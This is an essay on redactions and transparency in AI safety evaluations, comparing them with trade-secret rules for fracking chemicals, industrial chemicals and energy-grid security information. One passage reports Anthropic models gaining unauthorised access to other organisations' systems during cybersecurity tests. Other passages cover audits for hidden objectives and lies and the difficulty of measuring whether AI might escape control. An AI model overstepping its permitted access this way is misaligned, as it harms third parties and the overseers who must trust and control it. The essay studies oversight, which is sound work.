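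METR had far more access in November but could publish far less. Readers can infer that METR's main conclusions are its own, since it says it was free to share them. They can also examine the remaining benchmark results, which give fairly loose support to the estimate that the pace of progress has doubled. According to Lorica, the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other developers. METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is harder for outsiders to assess.

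METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the coming year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers must take METR's word on the finding that matters most for any forecast.

Readers should not guess which way the missing evidence points. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger argument than the one it was allowed to make publicly. He may be right, and the redacted evidence may be the most informative available, but METR also says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

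METR was able to correct the impression left by Anthropic's public statement that the speedup had not yet reached a factor of two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic allowed METR to publish the figure, from which readers can learn a good deal without learning how the company trains its models.

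### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator's access depends on what employees feel free to say. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three also wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged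 colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public evidence does not show who is right. The two accounts may overlap, since a researcher could break a rule on sensitive information while trying to give an evaluator a full answer. A company is entitled to such rules, and it would be unreasonable to expect OpenAI to ignore a real breach just because the information went to an evaluator. But if the staff whose work includes talking to an evaluator cannot tell which answers are allowed, everyone else has good reason to say as little as possible. The evaluator would then learn little, even with wide formal access.

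California's whistleblower law does not clearly protect employees who speak to METR, because it covers reports to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and METR is neither. An evaluator's contract with a company could fill this gap by stating which subjects the company's staff may discuss and barring the company from punishing anyone who answers questions within those limits. The contract should also require the company to settle any dispute about the limits with the evaluator, so that employees don't have to guess what they may say.

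### How much access an audit needs

Evaluators tend to ask for as much access as possible, while companies tend to offer as little as they can. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that the two sides have more to bargain over than access, because an auditor can sometimes make up for limited access with more queries or a larger auditing program. For each combination of these resources, the researchers tried auditing programs of several designs and recorded the best score. Two combinations with the same score are equally good for that audit. Suppose an auditor who sees only a model's answers does as well with 100 queries as one who sees its hidden layers does with 20. The company could then keep the hidden layers private and allow 100 queries instead of 20 without making the audit less effective.

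Wider access to a model's internals sometimes failed to improve auditing programs' results on kinds of lies they had not seen in training, even though access might seem most useful there. Using a larger auditing program still helped. In an earlier experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite, however, a team with a model's weights and training data found an objective that its makers had hidden in it, while a team that could only query the model did not.

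The scores are also a lower bound, because a better auditing method might get more out of the same resources. A company should not use them to prove that an evaluator needs no more access. The scores also don't cover the kind of work METR did in November. To learn how quickly a company is improving a model, an evaluator has to consult internal records and staff, because querying the model will not reveal it. Goyal and colleagues say that others could extend their method to documents and logs, but their own experiments include neither.

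Preparing records for an outside evaluator can reveal problems before the evaluator reads them. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan had missed some transcripts, which staff discovered in August while gathering material to share with METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Preparing to share material with METR improved Anthropic's own search, and this benefit did not depend on METR publishing anything.

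More access usually means fewer evaluators. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators who see a lot with a larger group of auditors who see less but are more independent. A regulator would benefit from having both, since outsiders with ordinary access can at least test whether a model behaves as an embedded team says it does. Companies also influence evaluators' resources other than access. METR relies partly on free tokens from developers, so they help determine how many tests it can run.

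### The White House accord

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, companies made a voluntary pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

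The companies will therefore have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor hired in December may have to agree on the scope of its work without knowing what the government will expect the company to have in place.

The commitment as announced is to hire an auditor, not to publish the auditor's findings, so a company could apparently meet the deadline with a firm that reports only to its board. Under the accord, the public will have to rely on whatever each company and its auditor agree to release. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would go further by making large developers publish their auditors' reports, though with redactions.

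That fits the administration's general preference, as Curi describes it, for letting the industry police itself. A White House official told Curi that the leading companies needed to agree on what they wanted. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, welcomed the companies' voluntary efforts at transparency but did not think their goodwill was enough. The accord will soon test whether it is, because each company can choose a strict or a lenient auditor.

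### Telling readers whether the cuts matter

METR states publicly whether redactions affect its conclusions, which is much better than saying nothing. A company then cannot quietly remove the awkward parts of a report, and officials learn that there is more to ask for. After METR's statement about the November assessment, Mowshowitz urged Congress to obtain the full version and supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

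The statement's value depends on how willing the evaluator is to argue with the company. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report* that its relationships with the companies had affected which redactions it contested. The admission is unusually frank, and there is no reason to think other evaluators are less susceptible to this influence.

Evaluators can also check companies' reasons for redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) compared drafts with and without the redactions and judged the redactions justified on balance. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined five redactions and found that one passage Anthropic had marked as intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. The passage may have deserved protection anyway, but the label matters under a law like California's, which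 lets developers redact trade secrets but not everything commercially sensitive.

A company can avoid outside review of its redactions by leaving sensitive details out of its report from the start. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. The report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, but gave readers only summaries of the results. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the rest. A report with no marked redactions can therefore still omit a lot.

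METR found a few of the November redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic had asked it to remove. Its table of missing evidence is useful, but readers cannot tell how much information the vaguer entries leave out.

Asking only whether a redaction changes the conclusion may be too crude. In the October review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. The withheld examples did not change that conclusion, but they did change METR's opinion of the company's monitoring, which will matter more as models become more capable. Evaluators could report, even roughly, how confident they would be with and without the redacted evidence, which would be more informative than a yes or no.

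Cotra (2026) makes a more fundamental objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish benchmark scores, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Accountants can audit a company in private because their profession agrees on how to keep accounts, but AI evaluators are still working out what good evidence looks like. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't correct the evaluators' mistakes or build on their methods.

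Anthropic responds that some of the material could help malicious actors or rivals, and that evaluators can share evidence and reasoned conclusions on its behalf. This is convincing when the evidence is fairly easy to interpret, such as a record of whether a safeguard was switched on. It is much less convincing for the evidence missing from the November assessment, which METR and Anthropic both found difficult to interpret. If the public cannot see such evidence, there is a strong case for giving it to a regulator, who could ask other experts to interpret it.

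## Trade-secret exemptions for fracking fluids and chemicals, and how claims are tested

Regulators of oil wells and industrial chemicals can sometimes overrule a company's secrecy claims, while an outside evaluator of an AI company can only report that it has redacted too much. American laws in both regulated fields required disclosure but exempted trade secrets, and at first they largely let companies decide what counted as one. The lawsuits and reforms that followed give some evidence of what happens to secrecy claims when someone checks them.

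Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, is a way of extracting oil and gas from rock that does not release them easily. A company pumps fluid, mostly water, down a well at high pressure to crack the rock, and sand in the fluid holds the cracks open. Chemical additives usually make up less than 1% of the fluid by mass, but a typical well in the early 2010s used about 1.5 million gallons of water, so even half a percent amounts to thousands of gallons. People who drank from nearby water wells wanted to know what the chemicals were.

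### The FracFocus registry

In 2010, Wyoming became the first state to require disclosure of fracking chemicals. In April 2011, the Ground Water Protection Council and the Interstate Oil and Gas Compact Commission opened FracFocus, a public website where companies could report the chemicals they had used at each well. Reporting was voluntary at first, but states soon began to require it. Konschnik and Dayalu (2016), in *Hydraulic fracturing chemicals reporting*, counted 28 states that required disclosure, 23 of which directed companies to FracFocus.

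Each form covers one well and lists the products in the fluid, the purpose of each product, and the ingredients with their maximum concentrations. It also gives each ingredient's CAS number, a unique identifier that anyone can use to look up the chemical. A company that considers an ingredient a trade secret writes something like "proprietary" in place of the name or number. The form did not require the company to give reasons.

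### How much companies withheld

The EPA's *Analysis of Hydraulic Fracturing Fluid Data from the FracFocus Chemical Disclosure Registry* (2015) began with 39,136 forms companies filed before March 2013. The agency converted the forms into a database, then removed duplicates, forms its software could not fully read, and forms for wells outside its study period of January 2011 to February 2013. That left 36,544 forms with about 1.2 million ingredient entries. To find the secrecy claims, the agency had to search for 239 different terms that companies had used.

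Companies claimed secrecy for 129,311 entries, or 11% of the total. About 71% of the forms contained at least one claim, and those forms had five on average. The proportion of forms with a claim was 48% in Pennsylvania, 76% in Texas and 91% in Utah. Texas supplied almost half of the forms, so the national figure depends heavily on what companies did there.

Konschnik and Dayalu analysed 96,449 forms that companies submitted between March 2011 and April 2015, and found that withholding had increased since 2013. Inside Climate News' *What Chemicals Are Used in Fracking?* gives the withholding rate they found for forms filed from 2013 onwards as 16.5%. Comparing this with the EPA's 11% gives only a rough idea of the increase, because the two teams cleaned the data separately.

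Neither figure measures overclaiming, because the researchers didn't check whether the ingredients met the legal test for a trade secret. The counts also exaggerate the number of secrets, because a company that uses the same secret ingredient at 1,000 wells makes 1,000 claims. The 71% figure is high partly because a form needed only one claim to count toward it, and the average form had about 33 entries. The increase after 2013 might not reflect more overclaiming either, if companies were using more new products.

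Konschnik and Dayalu also found that withholding rates appeared to be unaffected by differences in states' legal requirements. This is harder to explain innocently, because stricter laws should have led to fewer claims if companies were claiming only what the law allowed. Perhaps the laws differed too little in practice, or companies did not expect anyone to enforce them. The researchers found that few companies met states' filing deadlines unless a state signaled that it would enforce them.

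Reporting and processing errors also made chemicals hard to identify, more often than secrecy did. The EPA could not use 35% of the ingredient entries because they had no valid CAS number, and secrecy claims can account for less than a third of those. Companies had left fields blank or mistyped numbers, and the agency's software had misread some unusual layouts. FracFocus later began rejecting entries without a CAS number, which was much easier than settling what counts as a trade secret.

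### Listing ingredients apart from products

A company may not mind the public knowing that it uses a chemical, as long as rivals don't learn which product contains it. Suppose it pumps two products into a well, one with three ingredients and the other with two. If the form lists the ingredients under each product, rivals learn part of each recipe. The company can instead list the two products separately from the five chemicals. People living nearby can then see everything that went into the well, but rivals have to work out which chemicals belong to which product.

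This format is called the systems approach. Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi describe it as protection against reverse-engineering, because it separates the chemicals from their functions. Konschnik and Dayalu found that withholding was four times lower when companies used it. This suggests that companies had been protecting the link between ingredient and product, and that many of the ingredients they withheld were not themselves secret.

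The comparison probably overstates the effect of the format, because companies chose whether to use it. Baker Hughes, a large oil services firm that adopted it, had already decided to publish all of its ingredients and might have withheld little in any format. Withholding also continued. Underhill (2024) found in FracFocus data from 2014 to 2022 that the mass of chemicals companies claimed as trade secrets had risen, although this could partly reflect more or larger fracking jobs.

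Separate lists also make some information harder to use. The EPA had trouble matching chemicals to their purposes on such forms. If one product leaks from its tank before being mixed with the others, emergency workers need to know what that product contains, which a list for the whole well does not show. Konschnik and Dayalu therefore recommend that the public get separate lists and that states keep the power to demand each product's ingredients.

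### The Wyoming case

Wyoming's 2010 rule required companies to give the state's Oil and Gas Conservation Commission the name, CAS number and concentration of every chemical. A company that wanted any of this kept secret had to write to the commission's supervisor, giving its reasons in one attachment and the chemicals in another. If the supervisor agreed, he removed the second attachment from the public file.

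He approved 50 of 52 requests, according to a count by Earthjustice, an environmental law group (Beck, 2012, *Conservation Groups Ask Court To Release Fracking Chemical Secrets*). Earthjustice's *Disclosing Fracking Chemicals In Wyoming* reports that these approvals hid the identities of more than 190 chemicals.

In November 2011 three organisations and the Powder River Basin Resource Council, a local landowners' and conservation group, asked the commission for the missing names and CAS numbers. The supervisor first replied that CAS numbers were not confidential, although they were blacked out in some of the documents he released. When the groups asked again, he said the numbers were trade secrets. He later explained that a rival could use them to reverse-engineer the products. The groups sued in March 2012, and Halliburton, one of the largest fracking companies, joined the case on the state's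 side.

A district judge ruled that the supervisor had acted reasonably, but the Wyoming Supreme Court reversed in March 2014. The opinion by Justice Davis (2014) in *Powder River Basin Resource Council v. Wyoming Oil & Gas Conservation Commission* held that, under the state's public records law, a court must decide for itself whether information is a trade secret, not just whether the supervisor acted reasonably. The state and any company that joins the case must prove that the information is a trade secret, and the judge can examine it in a closed hearing.

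The court also had to choose between three definitions of a trade secret:

- **The definition under FOIA.** A secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that a company uses to make a product, and that results from innovation or substantial effort. The secret must relate directly to the process of production.
- **The definition in the *Restatement*, an influential summary of American law.** Any business information that is valuable and secret enough to give its owner an economic advantage.
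- **The definition in the Uniform Trade Secrets Act.** The usual commercial test, which covers almost any valuable information that its owner keeps secret.

The court chose the FOIA definition, the narrowest of the three. Davis reasoned that the other two exist to prevent unfair competition, whereas a public records law exists to let people see what their government is doing. Wyoming's law also had a separate exemption for confidential commercial information, which a broad definition of a trade secret would have made redundant.

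The court expressly declined to decide whether a single ingredient could be a trade secret, because experts disagreed about how much a rival could learn from it. It also left the state free to claim the exemption for confidential commercial information instead. Earthjustice therefore overstates the ruling when it writes that the court rejected the industry's argument for withholding the chemicals as trade secrets.

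The parties settled in January 2015, before any judge had applied the new definition to a chemical. Companies had to reapply for secrecy for 128 chemicals, 24 of them Halliburton's, within 90 days, and the commission had another 90 days to decide. According to Storrow (2015), in *Wyoming, Halliburton agree to greater fracking disclosure*, each application had to answer specific questions:

- Has anyone disclosed the chemical elsewhere?
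- What has the company done to keep it confidential?
- How unusual is the chemical in the industry?
- How would disclosure let a rival work out the wider formula?

Companies could avoid the questions by publishing their chemicals in a separate list. Wyoming Public Media's *Suit Results in Overhaul of Wyoming Fracking Chemical Regs* (2015) notes that Schlumberger and Baker Hughes were already doing so.

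The Associated Press (2015) reported that by late May the supervisor had approved six applications and rejected three or four. He sent the rejected applications back for lack of information, so the rejections do not show that the chemicals weren't secret. The companies that did not reapply are better evidence of overclaiming. The supervisor said some of them had let their claims lapse because the once-secret chemicals were now widely used in the industry. Without the settlement, the state would have kept protecting those chemicals, because nothing had required anyone to review the claims again.

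Under the new process, Halliburton also made a more serious case for secrecy when it applied to protect a chemical in a foaming agent called AQF-2. It said that it had spent $1.4 billion over five years on the technology, that products like AQF-2 raised a well's output by about 25% compared with competitors' treatments, and that disclosure would cost it around $375 million. The company had an incentive to overstate these figures, but they give a regulator something to check, unlike a bare assertion of trade secrecy.

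### Pennsylvania's terms for doctors

Pennsylvania's dispute was about limits on how people could use the secret once they obtained it. A 2012 law known as Act 13 let a health professional ask a company for the identity and amount of a secret chemical to diagnose or treat a patient. The health professional had to make the request in writing, explain why the information was necessary and sign a confidentiality agreement. In an emergency, the company had to disclose the chemical at once if the health professional verbally agreed to keep it confidential, but it could demand the paperwork later.

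Act 13 did not specify what the confidentiality agreement could contain. In September 2016, more than four years after the law passed, the state board responsible for writing the regulations still had not done so. Mehernosh Khan, a doctor from the Pittsburgh suburbs, joined a lawsuit against the law. According to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court (2016), he feared he would have to break the agreement by sharing information with other doctors treating the patient, keep quiet and neglect his professional duties, or turn such patients away.

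A lower court upheld these provisions in 2014, reasoning that doctors could share the information with others treating the same patient. Khan and his fellow plaintiffs replied that the law contained no such exception, although other right-to-know laws did, and that state rules required doctors to record the cause of an illness in the patient's file. Judge McCullough, who dissented in the lower court, read the provisions to mean that a doctor who had worked out how to treat an unfamiliar case of poisoning could not publish the findings in a journal or help another hospital that later saw a similar case.

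The state defended the provisions before the Supreme Court in two sentences, arguing that limiting the spread of trade secrets had a rational basis and that the limits applied equally to the whole industry. The court struck the provisions down in September 2016. According to *Act 13*, a page by the Delaware Riverkeeper Network, one of the plaintiffs, the court held that the provisions were a "special law", meaning one that unfairly favours a particular group. The ruling therefore does not establish that doctors have a general right to share trade secrets.

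The same problem can arise wherever a law gives someone confidential access. The recipient needs to know whom they may tell, and in what circumstances, before they see the secret. A safety official who learns of a dangerous flaw in one company's AI model may need to warn that company's competitors, much as a doctor may need to warn another hospital. But SB 53 does not list other developers among the permitted recipients of incident reports.

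### The chemicals law before and after 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the main federal law on industrial chemicals, let companies mark information in their EPA filings as confidential. A claim stood indefinitely unless the agency challenged it. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about 95% of companies' notices about new chemicals included confidentiality claims. The EPA challenged about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of them.

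That withdrawal rate probably overstates the share of all claims that were unjustified, because the agency picked claims it already suspected. But it shows that companies made claims they were not prepared to defend. The EPA lacked the staff to challenge many more, so a company with a weak claim ran little risk.

Congress rewrote the rules in 2016 and gave the agency's reviewers a more regular role:

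- **Substantiation.** A company must justify most claims when it makes them. Some information is exempt from this requirement, including customers' names and details of manufacturing processes.
- **Review.** The EPA must review nearly all claims that hide the identity of a chemical already on the market. It must also review a representative sample of at least a quarter of the other claims that need substantiation. It normally has 90 days to decide.
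- **Expiry.** Protection generally lasts ten years. A company can renew it, but has to justify the claim again.
- **A public description.** A company that hides a chemical's identity must supply a generic name that describes its structure, so readers learn roughly what kind of substance it is.

If the EPA rejects a claim, the company has 30 days to go to court before the agency publishes the information. The Act also denies protection to health and safety studies, apart from details such as how a company makes a chemical.

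Reviewing a sample of claims is a sensible compromise. It spares the agency most of the work, and a company that does not know which of its claims will be reviewed has a reason to justify all of them. How well this works depends on what happens to a company that loses. If it only has to publish what it should have published anyway, it has little reason not to make a weak claim.

Expiry deals with claims that were valid when the company made them but may no longer be. Nobody has to prove that the secret has lost its value, because the claim lapses unless the company renews it, and some companies will not bother, as in Wyoming. The first ten-year terms under the reformed law ended in June 2026.

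### Applying these remedies to AI safety documents

Frontier developers redact their safety frameworks under rules closer to the old chemicals law than to the new one. In California no official has to check a developer's reasons for a redaction, and the redaction never expires.

The questions from the Wyoming settlement would work for AI with few changes. A developer that redacts the description of a safety test could tell the state whether its staff have described the test in a paper or a talk, whether other developers use a similar one, and what a rival could do with the redacted passage. The answers would take perhaps a page for each redaction, and a developer that could not provide them would have a weak trade-secret claim.

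A ten-year term would be far too long for AI. Most test results lose their commercial value within a few model generations, and SB 53 only requires developers to keep the unredacted text for five years. A term of a year or two would suit most trade secrets better, with renewal for the few that stay valuable. Redactions that protect public safety need a different rule, because instructions for misusing a model can stay dangerous long after the model is out of date.

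Separate lists would help less. A developer could publish one list of the dangers it tests for and another of the methods it uses, without revealing which method goes with which danger. That would protect a clever method while letting readers see whether the developer had overlooked a danger. But the format should link each test result to a specific model, because someone deciding whether to install a particular model learns little from knowing that one of the company's models can help with a cyberattack.

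### Hattingh's two proposals

One of the two changes Hattingh proposed to the state bills of 2025 was a public-interest exception. A developer could not redact a trade secret that the public needed in order to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still redact the passage on other grounds, such as national security. The law could also settle some cases in advance, for example by stating that model weights always stay secret and that descriptions of safety tests must be full enough for readers to judge the tests.

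Laws in other fields already contain similar exceptions. Hattingh mentions a California statute that denies trade-secret protection to certain health and safety data, and Pennsylvania's storage-tank rules, which can require a company to disclose a trade secret that matters to public health or the environment.

The other proposal was a procedure for contesting redactions:

1. The developer sends its redactions to the state attorney general, with its reasons.
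2. The attorney general judges them against the legal standard.
3. If the attorney general objects, the developer can defend the redaction or suggest another way to inform the public.
4. The developer publishes a revised document.

A legislature could make the review compulsory or optional and could assign it to an independent body. Hattingh notes that one federal law on hazardous chemicals lets members of the public petition for a challenge, which would help if officials were too busy or too timid to start one.

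Hattingh considers the exception more important, mainly because it would keep developers from expecting permanent secrecy. The experience with chemicals suggests that a right to challenge redactions matters more. Companies in Wyoming gave up claims when they had to explain them, without any public-interest exception. A right to challenge would catch false claims straight away, whereas the exception is needed only for information that really is a trade secret.

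The exception would matter most for a safety test like the one in Hattingh's example, which is efficient and easy for rivals to copy. The developer would have to reveal enough for the public to judge the test, and might lose its advantage. Society would gain if other companies copied a better safety test, but the developer would have less reason to invent the next one. A legislature could preserve more of that incentive by letting the developer disclose the full test only to the state, while publishing evidence that it works.

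Hattingh argues that the exception would place little burden on developers, because they would still make the first judgment about what to redact and could often inform the public without giving up the secret. This does not address the work the state would have to do. In Wyoming, a lawyer for the Powder River council doubted that the commission had the time and resources to review the claims properly, while a state official said the new guidelines would not be difficult to carry out. A state AI office would oversee far fewer companies than an oil and gas regulator does, and it could review a sample if there were too many documents. It should also review claims after publication, because a 90-day review beforehand could delay a safety report until the next model was out.

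**Leaks.** The attorney general's copy could be stolen, a risk Hattingh does not discuss. But the procedure requires only the redacted passages and the reasons for them, and a safety framework should not contain anything as valuable as model weights. Officials could read the most sensitive passages at the company and take away only a hash.

The most serious objection concerns expertise. Wyoming's legislature requires the oil and gas supervisor to be a petroleum engineer or geologist with at least ten years' experience, while the lawyers in an attorney general's office may not be able to tell whether a training method is new. They could still answer some of the Wyoming questions, such as whether a company has already disclosed something, because that requires a search and not technical expertise. They would need independent experts for the remaining questions. Hattingh doubts that auditors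 chosen by the developers would have the interest or the skill to do this work.

### Redactions under SB 53 so far

So far, little public evidence shows how developers use SB 53's redaction clause. The best evidence about AI developers' redactions comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. One review found that Anthropic had mislabelled one of five redacted passages. Five redactions by one company are far too few to estimate how often developers overclaim, and METR could check them only because Anthropic let it.

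Counting redactions in published frameworks would also be a poor way to measure secrecy. A FracFocus form has a space for every ingredient, so readers can see when a company has withheld one. A safety framework is written as free-form prose, so a company that describes its tests vaguely may have nothing to redact, while a more open company that blacks out a few lines looks secretive. California could make companies easier to compare by giving developers a standard form for the basic facts, with a space for each test and its result.

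SB 53's redaction clause lets a developer redact its own trade secrets but does not mention anyone else's. Martinez, writing for the *American University Business Law Review*, points out that developers often hold other companies' secrets, such as licensed data or an outside evaluator's methods, under non-disclosure agreements. A developer that publishes such a secret risks a lawsuit, and one that redacts it could face a state penalty unless it can show that another law required the redaction.

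At present the lawsuit is the more likely of the two, because the supplier will recognise its own secret if it is published, while the state cannot see what has been redacted. A cautious company will therefore redact when in doubt. Martinez recommends that developers rewrite their agreements to allow the disclosures that SB 53 requires. That would remove one honest reason for redacting too much, but the state would still need to read some of the redacted passages to find out whether companies were hiding information for less honest reasons.

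## Security designations for energy infrastructure information

A claim that information would help an attacker is harder to test than a trade-secret claim, which an official can test by asking what a rival would gain from the information. The attack may never have happened, and the government itself often makes the claim. US energy regulators have faced this problem for more than twenty years. They use the label Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII) to shield information about energy infrastructure from public release without formally classifying it. FOIA has no general exemption for dangerous information, but CEII provides one for this industry. The label covers details that could help someone black out a city and, since 2020, the names of electricity companies that broke cybersecurity rules.

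### How the label came about

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the interstate trade in electricity and gas and licenses hydroelectric dams. Shortly after the September 11, 2001 attacks, it removed from its public files documents likely to contain detailed specifications of critical infrastructure, and told people who wanted them to file FOIA requests. But FOIA exemptions would usually have blocked those requests, even from someone with a good reason, such as a landowner on the route of a proposed pipeline. So in 2003 FERC set up a separate process for people with a legitimate need for the information.

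The 2003 rules created no new exemption. According to LexBlog, FERC relied on FOIA's general exemptions and had to fit each document into one of them. Congress provided a firmer legal basis in December 2015 with the FAST Act, a transport law that also covered electric grid security. The Act exempts CEII from FOIA and from state and local public-records laws. It allows both FERC and the Energy Department to designate information as CEII, and requires FERC to write the criteria and procedures.

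FERC's *Regulations Implementing FAST Act Section 61003* (2016), issued as Order 833, defines critical energy/electric infrastructure information (CEII). Under the Act, any part of the bulk-power system, roughly the network of large power stations and high-voltage lines, is critical if its loss would harm national security, economic security, or public health or safety. CEII includes any unclassified information "related to" this infrastructure that FERC or the Energy Department has designated as CEII. FERC also kept its older category, which includes gas pipelines and dams, because an attacker could shut down a power station by cutting off its gas.

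The phrase "related to" could cover almost anything an electricity company does, so the limits on the label come mostly from how FERC applies it.

### From filing to appeal

Suppose a power company files a study showing which of its substations would overload if another one failed. Under Order 833, the study would go through these steps:

1. The company asks FERC to treat the study as CEII and explains why it qualifies. When FERC's own staff write a sensitive document, an official called the CEII Coordinator decides, after consulting the head of the relevant office.
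2. The company separates the sensitive parts from the rest as far as it can, usually by filing a redacted version for the public.
3. FERC puts the full study in its non-public files. Staff treat it as CEII but do not check the claim or formally designate the study.
4. Someone asks for the study, through FOIA or the CEII process. The Coordinator then reviews the claim and gives the company at least five business days to comment before any release.
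5. If the study qualifies, the requester can still see it by showing a legitimate need and signing a non-disclosure agreement. FERC weighs the need against the sensitivity of the information.
6. Either side can appeal to FERC's general counsel, who normally has 20 business days to decide. The loser can then go to a federal court.
7. The designation lasts for up to five years, unless FERC renews it.

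Nobody checks the claim until someone asks for the document, which is a weak point. In 2016 FERC was receiving more than 7,000 CEII documents a year and about 200 requests. If each request had concerned a single document, FERC would have reviewed less than 3% of a year's filings. Some requests surely covered several documents, but most claims probably went unexamined. The Hydropower Reform Coalition, which campaigns on the effects of dams, wanted the public to be able to get a ruling as soon as a company filed. FERC replied that reviewing everything on arrival would be too much work and that anyone could file a request on the same day. It did not consider reviewing a sample of the claims, which the EPA must now do for secrecy claims about chemicals.

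The five-year limit is also weaker than it looks, because information does not automatically become public when its designation expires. Trade associations wanted FERC to renew designations automatically unless someone objected, and a pipeline company, Tallgrass, wanted them to last as long as the pipeline. FERC refused both requests because the Act requires it to renew each designation specifically. But it decided that information would stay non-public after a designation expired until the Coordinator ruled that it no longer qualified. The Coordinator rules only when someone requests the information, when staff see a need, or when the company gives up its claim.

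FERC had a sensible reason not to release the documents automatically. Automatic release would have put thousands of unread documents online each year, and some would still have been dangerous because electrical equipment can stay in use for decades. FERC could have dealt with that danger by making companies apply for renewal and justify it, as the reformed chemicals law does.

The process for access is more impressive. Requesters have included academics, landowners, public interest groups and renewable energy organisations. They must explain how their work depends on the information, why other information would not do and how long they need it. The non-disclosure agreement lets them use the information only for the purpose they gave and discuss it only with other authorised recipients. They must store it securely, return or destroy it if FERC asks, and report any leak, and FERC can audit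 them.

Industry groups wanted harsher terms. NERC, which enforces grid reliability standards, asked FERC to run background checks on requesters and compare their names with watch lists. Trade associations suggested penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the agreement. FERC preferred to check requesters' legitimacy when it saw a need, and left the existing civil sanctions in place. Access for vetted outsiders may be the most useful part of this system to copy for AI oversight, since FOIA makes no provision for it.

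FERC also limited what the label could cover. The name or general location of a facility would not normally qualify. A company could request an exception for a fact that was not already public, such as the location of a warehouse with a spare transformer, but it had to justify the request. An analysis that used CEII would stay public unless readers could work out the protected details from it.

The trade associations also asked FERC to presume that all information about compliance with reliability standards was CEII. They argued that a company might struggle to justify each item in advance, because harmless facts could become dangerous in combination. FERC rejected the presumption as "unduly broad" and warned that it could lead to secrecy for all infrastructure information, critical or not. Four years later, its staff took a very similar approach to cybersecurity violations.

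### The Energy Department's stricter rule

The Energy Department issued its own CEII rule in March 2020. It said that it was following FERC's criteria and that the differences in procedure were largely inconsequential. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a non-profit that uses the department's data in its research, disagreed and challenged the rule in court. The judgment by Rogers (2021), in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. DOE*, sets out the differences that the Union objected to:

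- Someone outside the federal government who wants CEII from the department must show that release would serve the national security interest. FERC asks only for a legitimate need, which it then weighs against the risk.
- The department has no special procedure for people taking part in its own proceedings.
- In deciding what to designate, the department considers whether information belongs to certain categories, including the reports that companies file about electrical emergencies.
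- The department may return or destroy material that turns out not to be CEII, which the Union feared would put public information out of reach of a FOIA request.

The requirement to show a national security interest could keep outage data from researchers who have a legitimate need for it. For example, a researcher studying whether poor neighbourhoods wait longer for their power to return after a storm would find it hard to argue that national security requires the study.

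The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., dismissed the case in May 2021 without deciding whether the rule was lawful. It held that the Union lacked standing to sue because it had not shown a real injury or a sufficiently likely one. At this stage the court had to assume that the Union was reading the rule correctly, and it agreed that the rule, read that way, made the department more likely to refuse a request. But officials would still use their discretion in each case, so the court considered any particular refusal too speculative. The Union also argued that the new procedures would take up staff time, but it raised this too late for the court to consider.

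The decision therefore mainly affects when critics can test the department's rule, and does not vindicate the rule itself. Critics may have to wait until a request is refused, even though the rule may discourage people from making requests in the first place.

### The list of critical substations

The best case for the label comes from a leak. In March 2014 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a FERC analysis of the grid's most important substations, which change the voltage of electricity and route it between lines. According to the newspaper, FERC had found that saboteurs could black out the country from coast to coast by disabling just nine of its 55,000 substations on a hot summer day. The newspaper did not print the list. The danger was real, since gunmen had shot at and disabled 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California, in April 2013.

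The case for keeping that list secret was unusually strong. An attacker could find substations on a map but could not easily work out which nine to attack, because that required a model of the whole grid. The owners could not quickly remove the danger, since a large transformer can take more than a year to replace. Engineers and officials who needed the list could get it in confidence, and ordinary readers would have learned little from it beyond the finding the newspaper printed.

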